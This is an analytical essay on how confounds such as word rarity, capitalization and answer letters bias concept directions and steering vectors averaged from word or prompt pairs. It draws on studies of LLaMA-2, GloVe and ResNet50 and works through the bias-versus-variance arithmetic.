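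Effective sample size also applies to word pairs. A clean list of m pairs has a squared error of V/m, and a contaminated list of n pairs has a squared error of β² + V/n. Setting these equal shows that 1,000 contaminated pairs give the same error as about 91 clean ones. A contaminated list of any size can match at most V/β² clean pairs, which is 100 here and equals the crossover count. For the error along the rarity direction alone, the limit is four clean pairs.

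However, the identity only covers errors that come from who is in the sample, and it assumes that each answer can be trusted. If a survey reaches the whole population, q is 1 and the error disappears. Some word lists have this kind of error. For example, the whole vocabulary may contain as many pairs with a rarer male word as with a rarer female word, and whoever made the list happened to think of the second kind. A complete list would then solve the problem. But a complete list of French and German nouns would still have a capital letter on every German noun. This is closer to a survey with a misleading question, where asking more people doesn't help. Meng calls such errors response bias and sets them aside as a much harder problem.

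### Testing each pair against the others

Researchers could compare the vaccine surveys with the CDC's count. They have no such reference for the direction of gender in LLaMA-2, so they rely on indirect checks, three of which Park and colleagues use.

For the leave-one-out test, they set one pair aside, compute the concept direction from all the others, and project the held-out difference vector onto it, using the causal inner product. They repeat this for every pair, so the direction never includes the pair being tested. For comparison, they also project the difference vectors of 100,000 random word pairs onto the concept direction. The real pairs lie substantially further along the direction than the random ones for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception is "thing to part", which has 13 pairs, such as "bus" and "seats".

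To see what this test can detect, take two difference vectors from the same list. Each is the shared part c + βf plus its own noise, and the noise is as likely to lower their dot product as to raise it. The expected dot product is therefore the squared length of the shared part:

‖c + βf‖² = 1 + β² = 1.25

The difference vectors of random word pairs have no shared part, because the order within each pair is random. Drawing "river" first and "seven" second is as likely as the reverse, and the two draws give opposite vectors, so the projections of random pairs onto any direction average zero.

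If we remove the concept from the list, so that the second words differ consistently from the first only in being rarer, the expected dot product is β², or 0.25. This is smaller than before but still above zero, so the held-out pairs still lie further along the direction than random pairs do. More pairs make this result clearer because the direction becomes less noisy. The average projection onto it rises from 0.14 with ten pairs to 0.35 with 100 and 0.48 with 1,000.

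Rarity would put a fair number of held-out pairs on each side of the histogram, since 31% of the gaps in the example have the opposite sign. With a confound that varies less from pair to pair, such as the second word of every pair being capitalized and the first never being, nearly all the held-out pairs could land on the same side.

Frequent to infrequent (32 pairs) and lower to upper case (34 pairs) are two examples from the 27 concepts in the results, and both passed. The frequency pairs also differ in strength, but "always" and "Always" differ almost only in capitalization. A list labeled as any other concept would also pass if all its second words were capitalized and none of its first words were.

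The leave-one-out test can show that a list has a shared direction, and passing isn't automatic, since the thing-to-part relation fails. But the test can't identify that direction, because random pairs are the wrong comparison. A better comparison would be pairs of unrelated words, ordered so that the second word is rarer than the first by as much as in the real pairs. In a long version of the example list, the real pairs would have an average projection of 1.12, and these rarity-matched pairs would have one of 0.22. The difference would show that the list contains more than rarity. The 0.22 would also be a sign that rarity contaminates the direction, because a clean direction would give zero.

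### Probing and steering with the direction

In their probe test, Park and colleagues took a little over 200 passages of random length from each of French and Spanish Wikipedia and multiplied the model's internal state after each passage by the French-to-Spanish direction. The products were mostly negative for French and positive for Spanish, as expected. The male-to-female direction did not separate the two languages, so the separation depends on which concept direction is used.

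This is better evidence than the leave-one-out test that the direction contains the intended concept, because the passages don't come from the word list. But a contaminated direction can also pass. The state's product with c + βf is its product with c plus β times its product with f. If f is unrelated to the difference between the two sets of passages, the f term only adds noise. If the passages have the same confound as the word list, the f term improves the separation. A French to German direction that includes capitalization would do very well on ordinary German text. The published test avoids this problem by using French and Spanish. A harder test for French to German would use messages from Germans who type without capitals.

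The steering test changes the model's output. Park and colleagues collected 15 sentence openings for which "king" was the most likely next word, such as "Long live the", and added increasing amounts of a steering vector to the model's internal state. The vector for male to female raised the log ratio of "queen" to "king" and left the log ratio of "King" to "king" almost unchanged. The vector for French to Spanish was supposed to affect neither ratio. With enough of the male to female vector, "queen" became the most likely continuation of "Long live the", and at the highest setting "king" was no longer among the top five words.

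This is the only one of the three tests that checks for unwanted effects. If the gender direction contained much capitalization, the ratio of "King" to "king" would have changed. The test can't detect rarity in the same way without two more words that differ in rarity and little else.

It is also less independent of the leave-one-out test than it appears. The steering vector is Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄, and the log ratio of two words is the internal state multiplied by their difference vector. Adding α times the steering vector therefore changes the log ratio by

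α · γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ ( γ(queen) − γ(king) )

This expression doesn't depend on the sentence, so all 15 openings must give the same change, which is α times the projection of one difference vector onto the concept direction. The leave-one-out test uses the same projection, except that here the direction comes from the full list. The 15 sentences do add information about which words rank highest, since that also depends on where the model started.

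Contamination even raises this measure. In the example, the average pair has a projection of 1 onto the pure concept direction and 1.12 onto the contaminated one. Pairs from the same list will always have a larger average projection onto the direction that includes their shared confound.

### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a direction can score if it has learned only the side features. They used ResNet50, a network that classifies images. They first trained an ordinary probe to recognize a concept such as "horse", using 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They ran this probe on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second probe to separate these 50 images from other images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse.

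Across 148 concepts, the ordinary probes classified new images correctly 81% of the time, and the probes that had no examples of the concept were correct 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious features, such as roads and vegetation for "car". They are probably right, but the 0.62 may slightly overstate how much. Some of the mistakes may be animals that look like horses, and a good probe should use the features they share with horses.

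They also tested the difference between the mean activations of images with and without the concept, which is the unpaired version of a mean difference vector. It classified 80.4% of normal images correctly, but accuracy fell to 53.5%, barely better than guessing, when they replaced the backgrounds with random ones. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which could explain some of the drop. The images were still usable, though, because the accuracy of a probe trained on outlines of the objects fell only from 63.3% to 59.0% on them.

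Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues varied the training set from 10 to 250 examples. The classifier probes kept getting more accurate as the set grew, while the difference of means was accurate with few examples but did not improve with more. They suggest that averaging gives too little weight to counterexamples. If a side feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images, the one exception hardly changes the mean, whereas a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate it.

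With more data, the difference of means also got worse on two other measurements. Its directions became more sensitive to irrelevant changes in the image, and the directions for different concepts became more similar. The additive model predicts this growing similarity if the lists share a confound. For two unrelated concepts whose lists both have a mean rarity gap of 0.5, the expected cosine between their directions is 0.07 with ten pairs each, 0.17 with 100 and 0.20 with 1,000, because averaging more pairs reduces the noise that hid the shared part. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues have a different explanation, that the directions settle in densely populated regions of the activation space. Their evidence comes from unpaired images, so it shows that this can happen to a mean difference, but not how often it happens with words.

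### When a steering vector stops changing

A natural way to choose how many prompt pairs to use for a steering vector is to add pairs until the vector stops changing. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured when this happens for 36 datasets, each about one behaviour. In every pair, the model reads the same question twice, once with an answer that matches the behaviour and once with the opposite answer. If the behaviour is preferring quick rewards, the two answers might be 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week.

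For each dataset, Braun averaged Llama 2 7B Chat's activation differences over 500 pairs to get a reference vector. He then drew 25 random subsets of those pairs at each size from 15 to 150, in steps of 15, and computed the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. He concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most cases, and used 250 in his other experiments.

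The conclusion about stability is reasonable, but the reference has the same bias as the subsets. The running example shows how little the figures say about the concept. If one compares subsets of a contaminated 500-pair list with the mean of the whole list, the expected cosine is

√( (1 + β² + V/500) / (1 + β² + V/m) )

for subsets of m pairs. This comes to 0.93 at 100 pairs and 0.96 at 150, so the example would meet the same standard as most of the 36 datasets. Its cosine with the concept at 150 pairs is only 0.84. A clean list with the same noise would reach 0.92 and 0.95, slightly lower than the contaminated one.

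The subsets also overlap with the reference, which raises the cosine further. Even if the differences were pure noise, the mean of 150 of the 500 pairs would have an expected cosine of about √(150/500), or 0.55, with the mean of all 500. Comparing two sets with no pairs in common would remove this effect but not the shared bias.

Elsewhere in the thesis, Braun makes a more demanding comparison between vectors built for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The prompts differed in whether they contained the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples. Vectors from different types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Some of the disagreement is expected because, as Braun points out, the model has to do different things when it is about to give an answer and when it has just given one.

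But the vectors also differed among prompts that all stopped before the answer. For two of these prompt types, one with an instruction alone and one with an instruction and examples, the vectors settled very quickly, with cosines above 0.9 between subsets and the full data. Yet the vectors from the different types had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. The two stable vectors therefore can't both be accurate, because directions with a cosine of 0.44 are 64 degrees apart, and at least one of them must be 32 degrees or more from any single direction that is supposed to represent the behaviour.

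The instruction prompts settled fast, and Braun found that their activation differences agreed more closely with one another. He expected instructions to bring out the behaviour more strongly, but their wording may also contribute to the fast convergence. If the same few phrases appear in pair after pair, whatever they add to the activations is a systematic confound, and it would speed up convergence just as a stronger concept would.

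Vectors tended to converge fastest on the datasets where steering worked best. Slow convergence is therefore still a useful sign that the differences have little in common, though fast convergence is much harder to interpret.

### More pairs also make a confound easier to find

The narrow interval around 0.5 in the running example is strong evidence of contamination to anyone who knows that f stands for rarity, and it is misleading only if nobody does. The same pairs that make the wrong direction look certain also make the confound easier to detect, if someone measures the gap.

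One can test for many confounds without a language model. The first step is to measure each word, by looking up how often it occurs in a large body of text, counting its letters, or checking for a capital. The second is to test whether the mean gap differs from zero, using the mean gap divided by σ/√n as the test statistic. If the measured gaps have the same mean and spread as in the example, a conventional test at the 5% level detects the confound in about 35% of lists with ten pairs, 81% of lists with 32 pairs and 99.9% of lists with 100.

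With a very long list of pairs, the size of the gap matters more than its significance. A mean gap of 0.1 would be clearly significant at 1,000 pairs, although it turns the direction by only about 6 degrees. Someone who tests twenty harmless properties at the 5% level should also expect one false positive.

Measuring gaps works only for properties that someone has thought of. Comparing lists from different sources can reveal others, and this also works better with more pairs. Suppose one gender list has a mean rarity gap of 0.5 and another has a mean gap of −0.5. With ten pairs in each list, the expected cosine between their directions is 0.20, compared with 0.33 for two lists with the same gap, and these are too close to tell apart with so few pairs. With 1,000 pairs in each, the expected cosines are 0.59 and 0.98, so at least one of the lists obviously contains something besides gender.

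The vaccine surveys show that such a comparison can reveal bias but can also understate it. In March 2021, the two large surveys differed by an average of 8.5 points in their state-level estimates of the share of people willing to be vaccinated. The samples were too large for chance to explain the difference, so at least one survey had to be biased. In May, the same two surveys overestimated the share of people who had already had a dose by 17 and 14 points. They differed by only about three points because both were wrong in the same direction.

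## Which differences between word pairs survive averaging, and are they confounds?

Plurals tend to be rarer than their singulars, so a singular-to-plural direction will probably encode some rarity however many pairs are averaged. Differences in the words' initial letters mostly cancel out. Word counts and spelling are enough to tell which properties survive averaging and which cancel. Deciding whether a surviving property is a confound or part of the concept is harder.

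### Sorting properties by their gaps

For any property measured on each word separately, such as its number of letters or the logarithm of its frequency, one can calculate the gap between the two words in every pair on the list. One can then calculate the mean of the gaps, their standard deviation, and the share of pairs whose gap has the same sign as the mean.

A difference between word pairs survives averaging when its mean across the pairs is not zero. A reader looking down the list notices how many gaps share a sign, which can mislead in both directions. In the running example, 31% of the gaps had the opposite sign, but the mean was still well above zero. If nine pairs have a gap of +1 and the tenth has a gap of −9, 90% of the pairs agree in sign, but the mean is exactly zero.

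A mean more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance, where the standard error is σ/√n for n pairs with standard deviation σ. Short lists need a higher threshold, such as 2.26 standard errors for ten pairs and 4.3 for three.

This test is about what would happen if the list grew. If the model represents the property, a direction already computed from the list includes the list's mean gap in that property, even if the gap arose by chance and another list would not have it.

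### Letters

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the pair "king" and "queen" fits several concepts. It could represent a change from male to female, from words starting with k to words starting with q, or from one playing card to the next lower one. Ruling out the last two requires other pairs.

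*Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020), a paper on removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings, uses ten gender pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues compiled in 2016. From male to female, the pairs are man and woman, boy and girl, he and she, father and mother, son and daughter, guy and gal, male and female, his and her, himself and herself, and John and Mary. The property "begins with an m" holds for only the male word in two pairs ("man" and "male"), which gives two gaps of −1, and for only the female word in two others ("mother" and "Mary"), which gives two gaps of +1. The other six gaps are zero, so the mean gap is zero and this property cancels out exactly.

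The difference in word length does not survive averaging, though it only just misses the threshold. The female word has more letters in five of the ten pairs, and the two words are equally long in the other five. The mean gap is 1.1 letters, or 2.2 standard errors from zero. Much of it comes from "daughter", which has five more letters than "son". Without that pair, the mean falls to 0.67 letters, but the standard deviation also falls, which puts the result just above the threshold for nine pairs. More pairs would probably confirm the gap, because English often forms the female noun by adding letters to the male one, as in "actress" and "princess". "Widower" and "widow" are one of the few exceptions.

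Park and colleagues' paper mentions the English to French pairs April and avril, house and maison, king and roi, queen and reine, down and bas, and east and est. The French word is longer in one pair, equally long in two and shorter in three. On average it is 0.3 letters shorter, which is one standard error from zero. That looks like scatter, but with only six pairs the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 letters shorter to 0.5 letters longer. It therefore includes a gap of one letter, which would not be small for words of this length.

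A language model receives tokens, not letters, so word length can confound a direction only if the model learned about length during training, for example from spelling tasks or because long words tend to occur in formal text. The sorting rule finds candidate confounds, some of which will have no effect on the vectors.

### Frequency

*Frequency lists*, from the Lancaster University language research center UCREL, gives word counts from the British National Corpus, about 100 million words of British English. One list separates imaginative writing, such as novels, from informative writing. The table shows counts per million words for a few words near the start of the alphabet. The rarity gap is how many times you have to halve the first word's frequency to reach the second's. A gap of 1 means the second word is half as common as the first, and a negative gap means it is more common.

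| Pair | Imaginative writing | Gap | Informative writing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age, ages | 129, 27 | 2.3 | 251, 37 | 2.8 |
| agreement, agreements | 24, 1 | 4.6 | 174, 36 | 2.3 |
| air, airs | 302, 2 | 7.2 | 175, 1 | 7.5 |
| agree, agreed | 64, 139 | −1.1 | 77, 143 | −0.9 |
| agree, agreeing | 64, 6 | 3.4 | 77, 9 | 3.1 |
| agree, agrees | 64, 3 | 4.4 | 77, 12 | 2.7 |

All three plurals are rarer than their singulars in both kinds of writing, and "accounts" is also rarer than "account". Among the verbs, "agreed" is nearly twice as common as "agree", but "accepted" is rarer than "accept". On this limited evidence, rarity would be a systematic confound for noun to plural but might largely average out for verb to past tense.

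The pair "air" and "airs" has by far the largest gap, but it isn't really a plural pair, because "airs" mostly means affected manners or tunes. Extreme gaps often come from a second meaning, so pairs that have them are worth checking. The lowest counts are also imprecise because UCREL rounds them to whole numbers, so a count of 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

The gap for "agreement" is 4.6 halvings in imaginative writing but 2.3 in informative writing, presumably because novels rarely mention several agreements at once. ConceptNet's *wordfreq*, a post about an open collection of word frequencies, warns that counts from a single resource tend to reflect that resource more than the language. The relevant frequencies for a difference vector are those in the model's training text, and a corpus of British books and newspapers is only a rough substitute.

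This matters most for English to French. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text is English, so at most 10% can be French. If "avril" is as common in the French text as "April" is in the English text, it is at least nine times rarer overall, a gap of 3.2 halvings or more. Nearly every pair on the list should have a gap in this direction. The exceptions are tokens such as "est" that also occur as fragments of English words.

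Here are the gaps side by side, with rarity taken from the informative writing:

| List | Property | Pairs | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Gaps above, at and below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | rarity | 3 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Noun to plural | letters | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Male to female | letters | 10 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 5, 5, 0 |
| Male to female | begins with m | 10 | 0 | 0.7 | 2, 6, 2 |
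| English to French | letters | 6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 |

The rarity gap of the plurals is 2.5 standard errors from zero, short of the 4.3 needed for significance with three pairs, so the case for it rests partly on general knowledge of English. The one-letter gap needs no test, because the spelling rule makes every regular plural longer than its singular by one letter or slightly more.

It is harder to tell whether the words in male to female pairs differ in rarity on average. "He" is more common than "she" in most large collections of English, but in other pairs either word could be more common, and Park and colleagues don't report the frequencies of the words on their lists. The mean gap of 0.5 in the running example is still an invented figure.

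Their lists also leave out any word that isn't a single token, which probably makes the gaps smaller than they would be in a full dictionary. Tokenizers give whole tokens to common strings, so a rare plural like "airs" is less likely to have one than "ages" is, and the pairs with the largest rarity gaps are the most likely to drop out. The same filter removes "princess", which is two letters longer than "prince". Still, there is no reason to expect the filter to bring the mean gap to zero.

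### Does frequency get into the vectors?

A difference in frequency between paired words contaminates a direction only if the vectors encode frequency. Earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues found that common and rare words occupy different regions of an embedding space, regardless of meaning. Wang and colleagues suspected that this also distorts gender directions, and tested this by changing the frequency of one word.

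They trained GloVe embeddings on a corpus of a billion English words and computed the difference vectors of the ten gender pairs, along with the cosine between every two of them. They then trained GloVe again on the same corpus, but with sentences containing "boy" sampled twice. The length of the difference vector for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%. The lengths of the other difference vectors changed much less. The one for "man" and "woman", for example, changed by 1.8%. The cosines between the boy-girl vector and the other nine also shifted more than the cosines among those nine. Doubling the sentences with "daughter" instead produced a similar pattern.

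Some of the change in the vectors may be noise, because GloVe starts from random numbers and two runs on the same corpus don't give identical embeddings. Wang and colleagues don't mention a repeat run on an unchanged corpus, which would have shown how large this noise is. The nine unaltered pairs are a partial substitute. If all ten pairs were equally noisy and frequency had no effect, the altered pair would show the largest change one time in ten, and in both experiments one time in a hundred. That is decent evidence for an effect, though some pairs are surely noisier than others.

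The 5.8% change in length is weak evidence of how much the direction changed. A vector that gets 5.8% longer may have grown along its own line, or it may have moved perpendicular to that line by 35% of its original length. Only the perpendicular movement changes the gender direction.

The experiment also changed more than frequency. Doubling the sentences that contain "boy" doubles the other words in them too, sometimes including "girl". We might even expect GloVe to keep much of the effect of doubling out of the word vectors. It fits the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a separate number for each word, to the logarithm of how often the two words occur near each other. Doubling a word's sentences adds log 2 to almost all of the logarithms involving that word, and the word's separate number could absorb nearly all of the increase without any change to its vector.

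More importantly, the experiment altered one pair at a time. It supports the claim that frequency affects a difference vector, but it can't show that frequency shifts many difference vectors in the same direction, because that depends on which word pairs are in the list.

### Why frequency must enter the unembedding vectors

In a model like LLaMA-2, there is no separate number for each word to absorb its frequency. The score of a token is just the dot product λ(x) · γ(y), so if some tokens are more common than others, the difference has to come from the vectors. The equation for a single pair makes this precise. Take the log ratio of the two words' probabilities and average it over many texts x:

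average of log [ P(second word | x) / P(first word | x) ] = λ̄ · ( γ(second word) − γ(first word) )

Here λ̄ is the model's average internal state over those texts. If we average both sides over all the pairs on a list, the right side becomes λ̄ · γ̃, where γ̃ is the mean difference vector. The left side becomes how much less likely the second words are than the first, averaged over texts and pairs.

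If the plurals on a list are a quarter as likely as their singulars by this measure, λ̄ · γ̃ is −ln 4, or about −1.4. Adding more pairs doesn't change this product if the mean gap stays the same. A clean direction, computed from words that are equally likely on average, would have a product of zero. So averaging can't remove an average gap in probability from the mean difference vector.

However, a token's average log probability is not quite the same as its log frequency. A token such as the second half of a fixed phrase may be almost certain in a few places and almost impossible everywhere else. Another token with the same overall count may be mildly likely everywhere, and its average log probability will be much higher. The two measures should usually correlate across a list, but a list balanced on corpus counts can still be unbalanced on average log probability.

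The equation also doesn't identify the cause of the gap. French words are unlikely in most of LLaMA-2's training text because they are French, so the product λ̄ · γ̃ would be strongly negative for English to French even if the model didn't represent rarity separately from language.

### A ready-made frequency direction

To measure how much rarity a direction contains, we need the rarity direction f. Park and colleagues provide an estimate of f with their frequent-to-infrequent concept, which has 32 pairs of synonyms.

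This direction overlaps highly with many other concepts under the ordinary dot product, but much less under the causal inner product. Park and colleagues show both sets of values only as shades in a heatmap, and they count the drop as a success for the causal inner product.

That may be right, but a contaminated list would produce the same drop. The causal inner product shrinks directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot, and in older word embeddings frequency is associated with the directions of largest variance. Suppose this holds for LLaMA-2 too, and the variance of the unembedding vectors is ten times as large along f as in other directions. In the running example, the contaminated direction c + 0.5f has a cosine of 0.45 with f under the ordinary dot product, but only 0.16 under the causal inner product. The cosine drops because rarity now has less weight, even though the list is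 the same and its second words are still rarer.

So the overlap under the ordinary product could come from rarity gaps in the word lists or from the geometry alone. Word counts could help decide between the two. If the gaps are responsible, the overlap with f should be largest for lists with large rarity gaps, close to zero for balanced lists, and negative for lists whose second words are more common. The published heatmaps can't show negative overlap because they plot absolute values.

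Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and the ordinary dot product performed worse there. They suggest that the origin of the space may matter in this model, because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. A shifted origin alone can't explain the result, since it cancels out in every difference vector. Sharing the vectors could still affect the result by shaping what they encode. Another possible explanation is a frequency component common to many lists.

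The synonym list is also an imperfect measure of f. "Terrible" is stronger than "bad" and five letters longer, and uncommon synonyms are often more formal. Any of these differences could cause an overlap between this direction and some other concept. Both words must also be single tokens, so the "infrequent" words are still fairly common. A direction fitted to the log frequencies of the whole vocabulary would cover a much wider range of frequencies and wouldn't rely on ChatGPT to identify rare words.

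### Confound or part of the concept?

If a property differs in the same direction across pairs and the model encodes it, one could object that it isn't a confound. For example, if every word ending in "-able" is longer than its verb, perhaps greater length is part of the concept, and a direction without it would be incomplete.

We can check whether a property that survives averaging is a confound by asking whether it is causally separable from the concept, meaning that each can change while the other stays fixed.

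A rarity component in a gender direction is clearly a confound, because both male and female words can be common or rare. "Man" and "widower" are both male but differ greatly in frequency, as do "woman" and "heroine" on the female side. The rarity component therefore comes from the choice of pairs.

Length is hardly a confound for the step from a verb to its "-able" form. Park and colleagues have six such pairs, among them "accept" and "acceptable". The ending adds four letters, or three when the verb drops an e, as in "achieve" and "achievable", so every pair of this kind differs in length. A version of the direction without the added length makes little sense, because nobody could say which words should define it.

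The answer changes somewhat if we define the concept by meaning instead of spelling. If the concept is "can be done to", then "eat" and "edible" qualify, as do "drink" and "potable", which differ in length by only two letters. The concept then constrains the length difference a little less, though still strongly. Whether a property belongs to the concept depends on what the concept is, and the label on a word list often doesn't specify that.

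Capital letters in German are an intermediate case. *When Language Representations Interact* examined 28 language pairs in the open models Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For Qwen, it reports that directions involving German overlap with directions for capitalization. According to the paper, this overlap comes from spelling conventions, which can affect the geometry without making the concepts inseparable.

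The separability test supports that view. People write "freund" in text messages, and "Ami" has a capital at the start of a sentence. Capitalization can vary while the language stays the same, which makes it a confound for French to German, even though German spelling requires it for nouns. Recomputing the direction from pairs without nouns, such as "déjà" and "bereits", would show how much the choice of words contributes. If the overlap with capitalization came from the nouns on the list, it should mostly disappear.

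The same paper calls its translations a practical proxy for ideal counterfactual pairs, and argues that results this consistent across many language pairs and three models are unlikely to come only from artifacts of the words. That argument is reasonable for quirks of individual words but much less convincing for capitalization, because German nouns are capitalized in every model's training text.

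A property can also pass the test when no usable list of word pairs would balance it. Rarity is separable from language, since English and French both have common and rare words. But for a model trained mostly on English, almost any French word is rarer than its translation. Balancing rarity would require pairing common French words with rare English ones, perhaps "maison" with "abode". Those two words differ in style, so removing one confound would add another.

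The test checks only whether the combinations exist, not how often they occur. Park and colleagues' causal inner product relies on the stronger assumption that the two concepts are nearly independent across the vocabulary. Capitalization and German probably violate this assumption, since a German token is more likely than a French one to be a capitalized noun. Two concepts can therefore meet the definition of separability and still have overlapping directions under the estimated product, even if the word list is unbiased.

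### When the correlated part is useful

Some users will want to keep a confound. Suppose someone uses the gender direction to sort new items into male and female, and the female items are rarer than the male ones, just as the female words on the list are. Rarity then helps distinguish the two groups, and removing it from the direction would make the sorting less accurate.

To put numbers on this, let the two groups differ by 1 along the concept direction c, and by 0.5, 0 or −0.5 along the rarity direction f. Let the items in each group scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and set the cutoff halfway between the groups. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the two directions classify this share of items correctly:

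| Rarity of the female items | Pure direction c | Contaminated direction c + 0.5f |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer by 0.5, as on the list | 84% | 87% |
| Same as the male items | 84% | 81% |
| More common by 0.5 | 84% | 75% |

The contaminated direction is three points more accurate on data like the word list, but three points less accurate when the correlation is absent and nine points less accurate when it is reversed. A user who is sure that new data will resemble the word list has good reason to prefer it. It is hard to be sure, though, because data from another year or source may have a different mix of words, and accuracy on the original data would not reveal the resulting errors.

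For someone who steers a model, the same component is a side effect. Adding 2(c + 0.5f) to the internal state raises the log ratio of a female word to its male partner by 2, if the pair differs by exactly c. The female word becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to the male one. But the log ratio of any two words that differ only by one unit of rarity also rises by 1, which makes the rarer word 2.7 times as likely relative to the common one. The model would start to favor unusual words in sentences that have nothing to do with gender. (Park and colleagues multiply their steering vectors by Cov(γ)⁻¹, which would weaken this effect if the vocabulary varies as much along f as it seems to in older embeddings.)

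Scores along the direction also become harder to interpret. If the direction contains rarity, a rare job title will score as more female than a common one even when the model associates neither with women. Someone who uses the scores to measure stereotypes would report a false bias or miss a real one.

Wang and colleagues had a more drastic intervention in mind. Hard Debias, an older method that theirs extends, removes the gender direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "doctor". Let a word have a component g along the true gender direction and r along rarity. Removing the contaminated direction c + 0.5f leaves a gender component of

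g − (g + 0.5r)/1.25 = 0.2g − 0.4r

A word with r = 0 keeps a fifth of its gender component. The procedure also gives a rare word that was neutral to begin with (g = 0, r = 1) a gender component of −0.4, which is on the male side. Wang and colleagues therefore remove a frequency-related component before they look for gender.

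## What happens when steering vectors are averaged from prompt pairs?

Word pairs are limited to the words a language offers. German nouns, for example, are capitalized whichever pairs are chosen. Steering vectors usually come from prompts that researchers write themselves, so for some side properties they can decide which member of each pair has the property and how often. Other properties are harder to control, and several experiments show how these affect a steering vector.

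### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used recipe. Later papers often cite it as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), after its conference version. The recipe starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a target behavior and the other its opposite. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, one question is whether the model consents to speaking in more slang, as its developers want. Answer (A) is yes and answer (B) is no.

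The model reads each question twice, once with the letter of the target answer at the end and once with the other letter. Both times, the researchers record the activation at the position of the letter, at one chosen layer L. They subtract the second activation from the first and average over all n questions:

v = (1/n) Σ [ a_L(question i, target letter) − a_L(question i, other letter) ]

To steer the model, they multiply v by a number such as 1 or −1 and add the result to the activation at every position after the user's prompt. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model trained for dialogue, had the strongest effect at layer 13 and the layers next to it.

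Panickssery and colleagues pair prompts that are identical up to the last letter, so that whatever the question contributes cancels in the subtraction. They argue that averaging over "hundreds of diverse contrast pairs" reduces noise and so captures the behavior more precisely than an earlier method that used a single pair.

Adding more pairs reduces the variance term V/n, while making the pairs more diverse can reduce the mean gap β, because questions with varied subjects and wording are less likely to share a side property. Several hundred questions written from one template would give a vector with little noise but possibly a large bias.

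### The answer letter

Pairing removes every confound except the answer letter, which differs between the two prompts in every pair. A difference vector therefore contains the behavior plus the difference between a prompt ending in "A" and one ending in "B". The sign of this letter difference depends on which letter marks the target answer.

Write ℓ for how far the letter moves the activation, compared with 1 for the behavior. The letter gap is +ℓ when "A" marks the target answer and −ℓ when "B" does. If "A" marks it in a share p of the questions, the mean gap is

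β = (2p − 1) ℓ

This is zero when p is one half and ℓ when "A" always marks the target. The table gives the squared error along the letter direction, using an invented value of 4 for ℓ. For comparison, the behavior has a squared length of 1.

| How "A" and "B" are assigned | 10 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" always marks the target | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| "A" has a 60% chance of marking it | 2.2 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
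| "A" has a 50% chance of marking it | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| "A" marks it in exactly half the questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The letter is a purely systematic confound in the first row, a mixture of systematic and idiosyncratic in the second, and purely idiosyncratic in the third. With ten questions, a 60% chance gives a similar error to a coin flip, but with 1,000 questions its error is about 40 times as large as the coin flip's. Exact balance is better than a coin flip for any number of questions because it leaves nothing to chance.

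A large ℓ is plausible because the activation comes from the letter's own position. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations along the directions in which they vary most, and those for "A" and "B" were always separate.

The paper's description of its method omits how often "A" marked the target answer, but its plots for the refusal dataset provide some evidence. At layer 9 of the 7B model, the activations separated by letter but not visibly by behavior. At layer 10, they also separated by behavior. If "A" had always marked the refusal, grouping the activations by letter would have been the same as grouping them by behavior, so they would have separated by behavior at layer 9 too. Each letter must therefore have marked the refusal in a fair number of questions, though not necessarily in half.

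Using every question twice, with the two answers swapped the second time, balances the letters exactly. The letter gaps are then +ℓ and −ℓ, which cancel. Swapping also balances answer position, since "A" is always the first option. However, the two versions share a question, so they add less information about the behavior than two separate questions would.

Balancing the answer letters doesn't balance the content of the answers. In the slang question, the corrigible answer is "Yes". *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) includes an example question about seeking power whose target answer also begins with "Yes". If most questions in a dataset work like this, agreement is a systematic confound even when the letters are balanced. Balancing agreement would take questions such as "Do you object to this change?", where the corrigible answer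 is "No".

### What the steering tests can rule out

Panickssery and colleagues tested each vector on 50 new questions in the same format. These are the average probabilities that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the target answer for three of the seven behaviors:

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
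| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

A vector that only made "A" more likely would make the target answer more likely in some questions and less likely in others. If the letters in the test are balanced, these changes would roughly cancel, so the large gains for corrigibility and survival instinct would have to come from something else. But if "A" usually marks the target in both the training and the test questions, this vector would score well.

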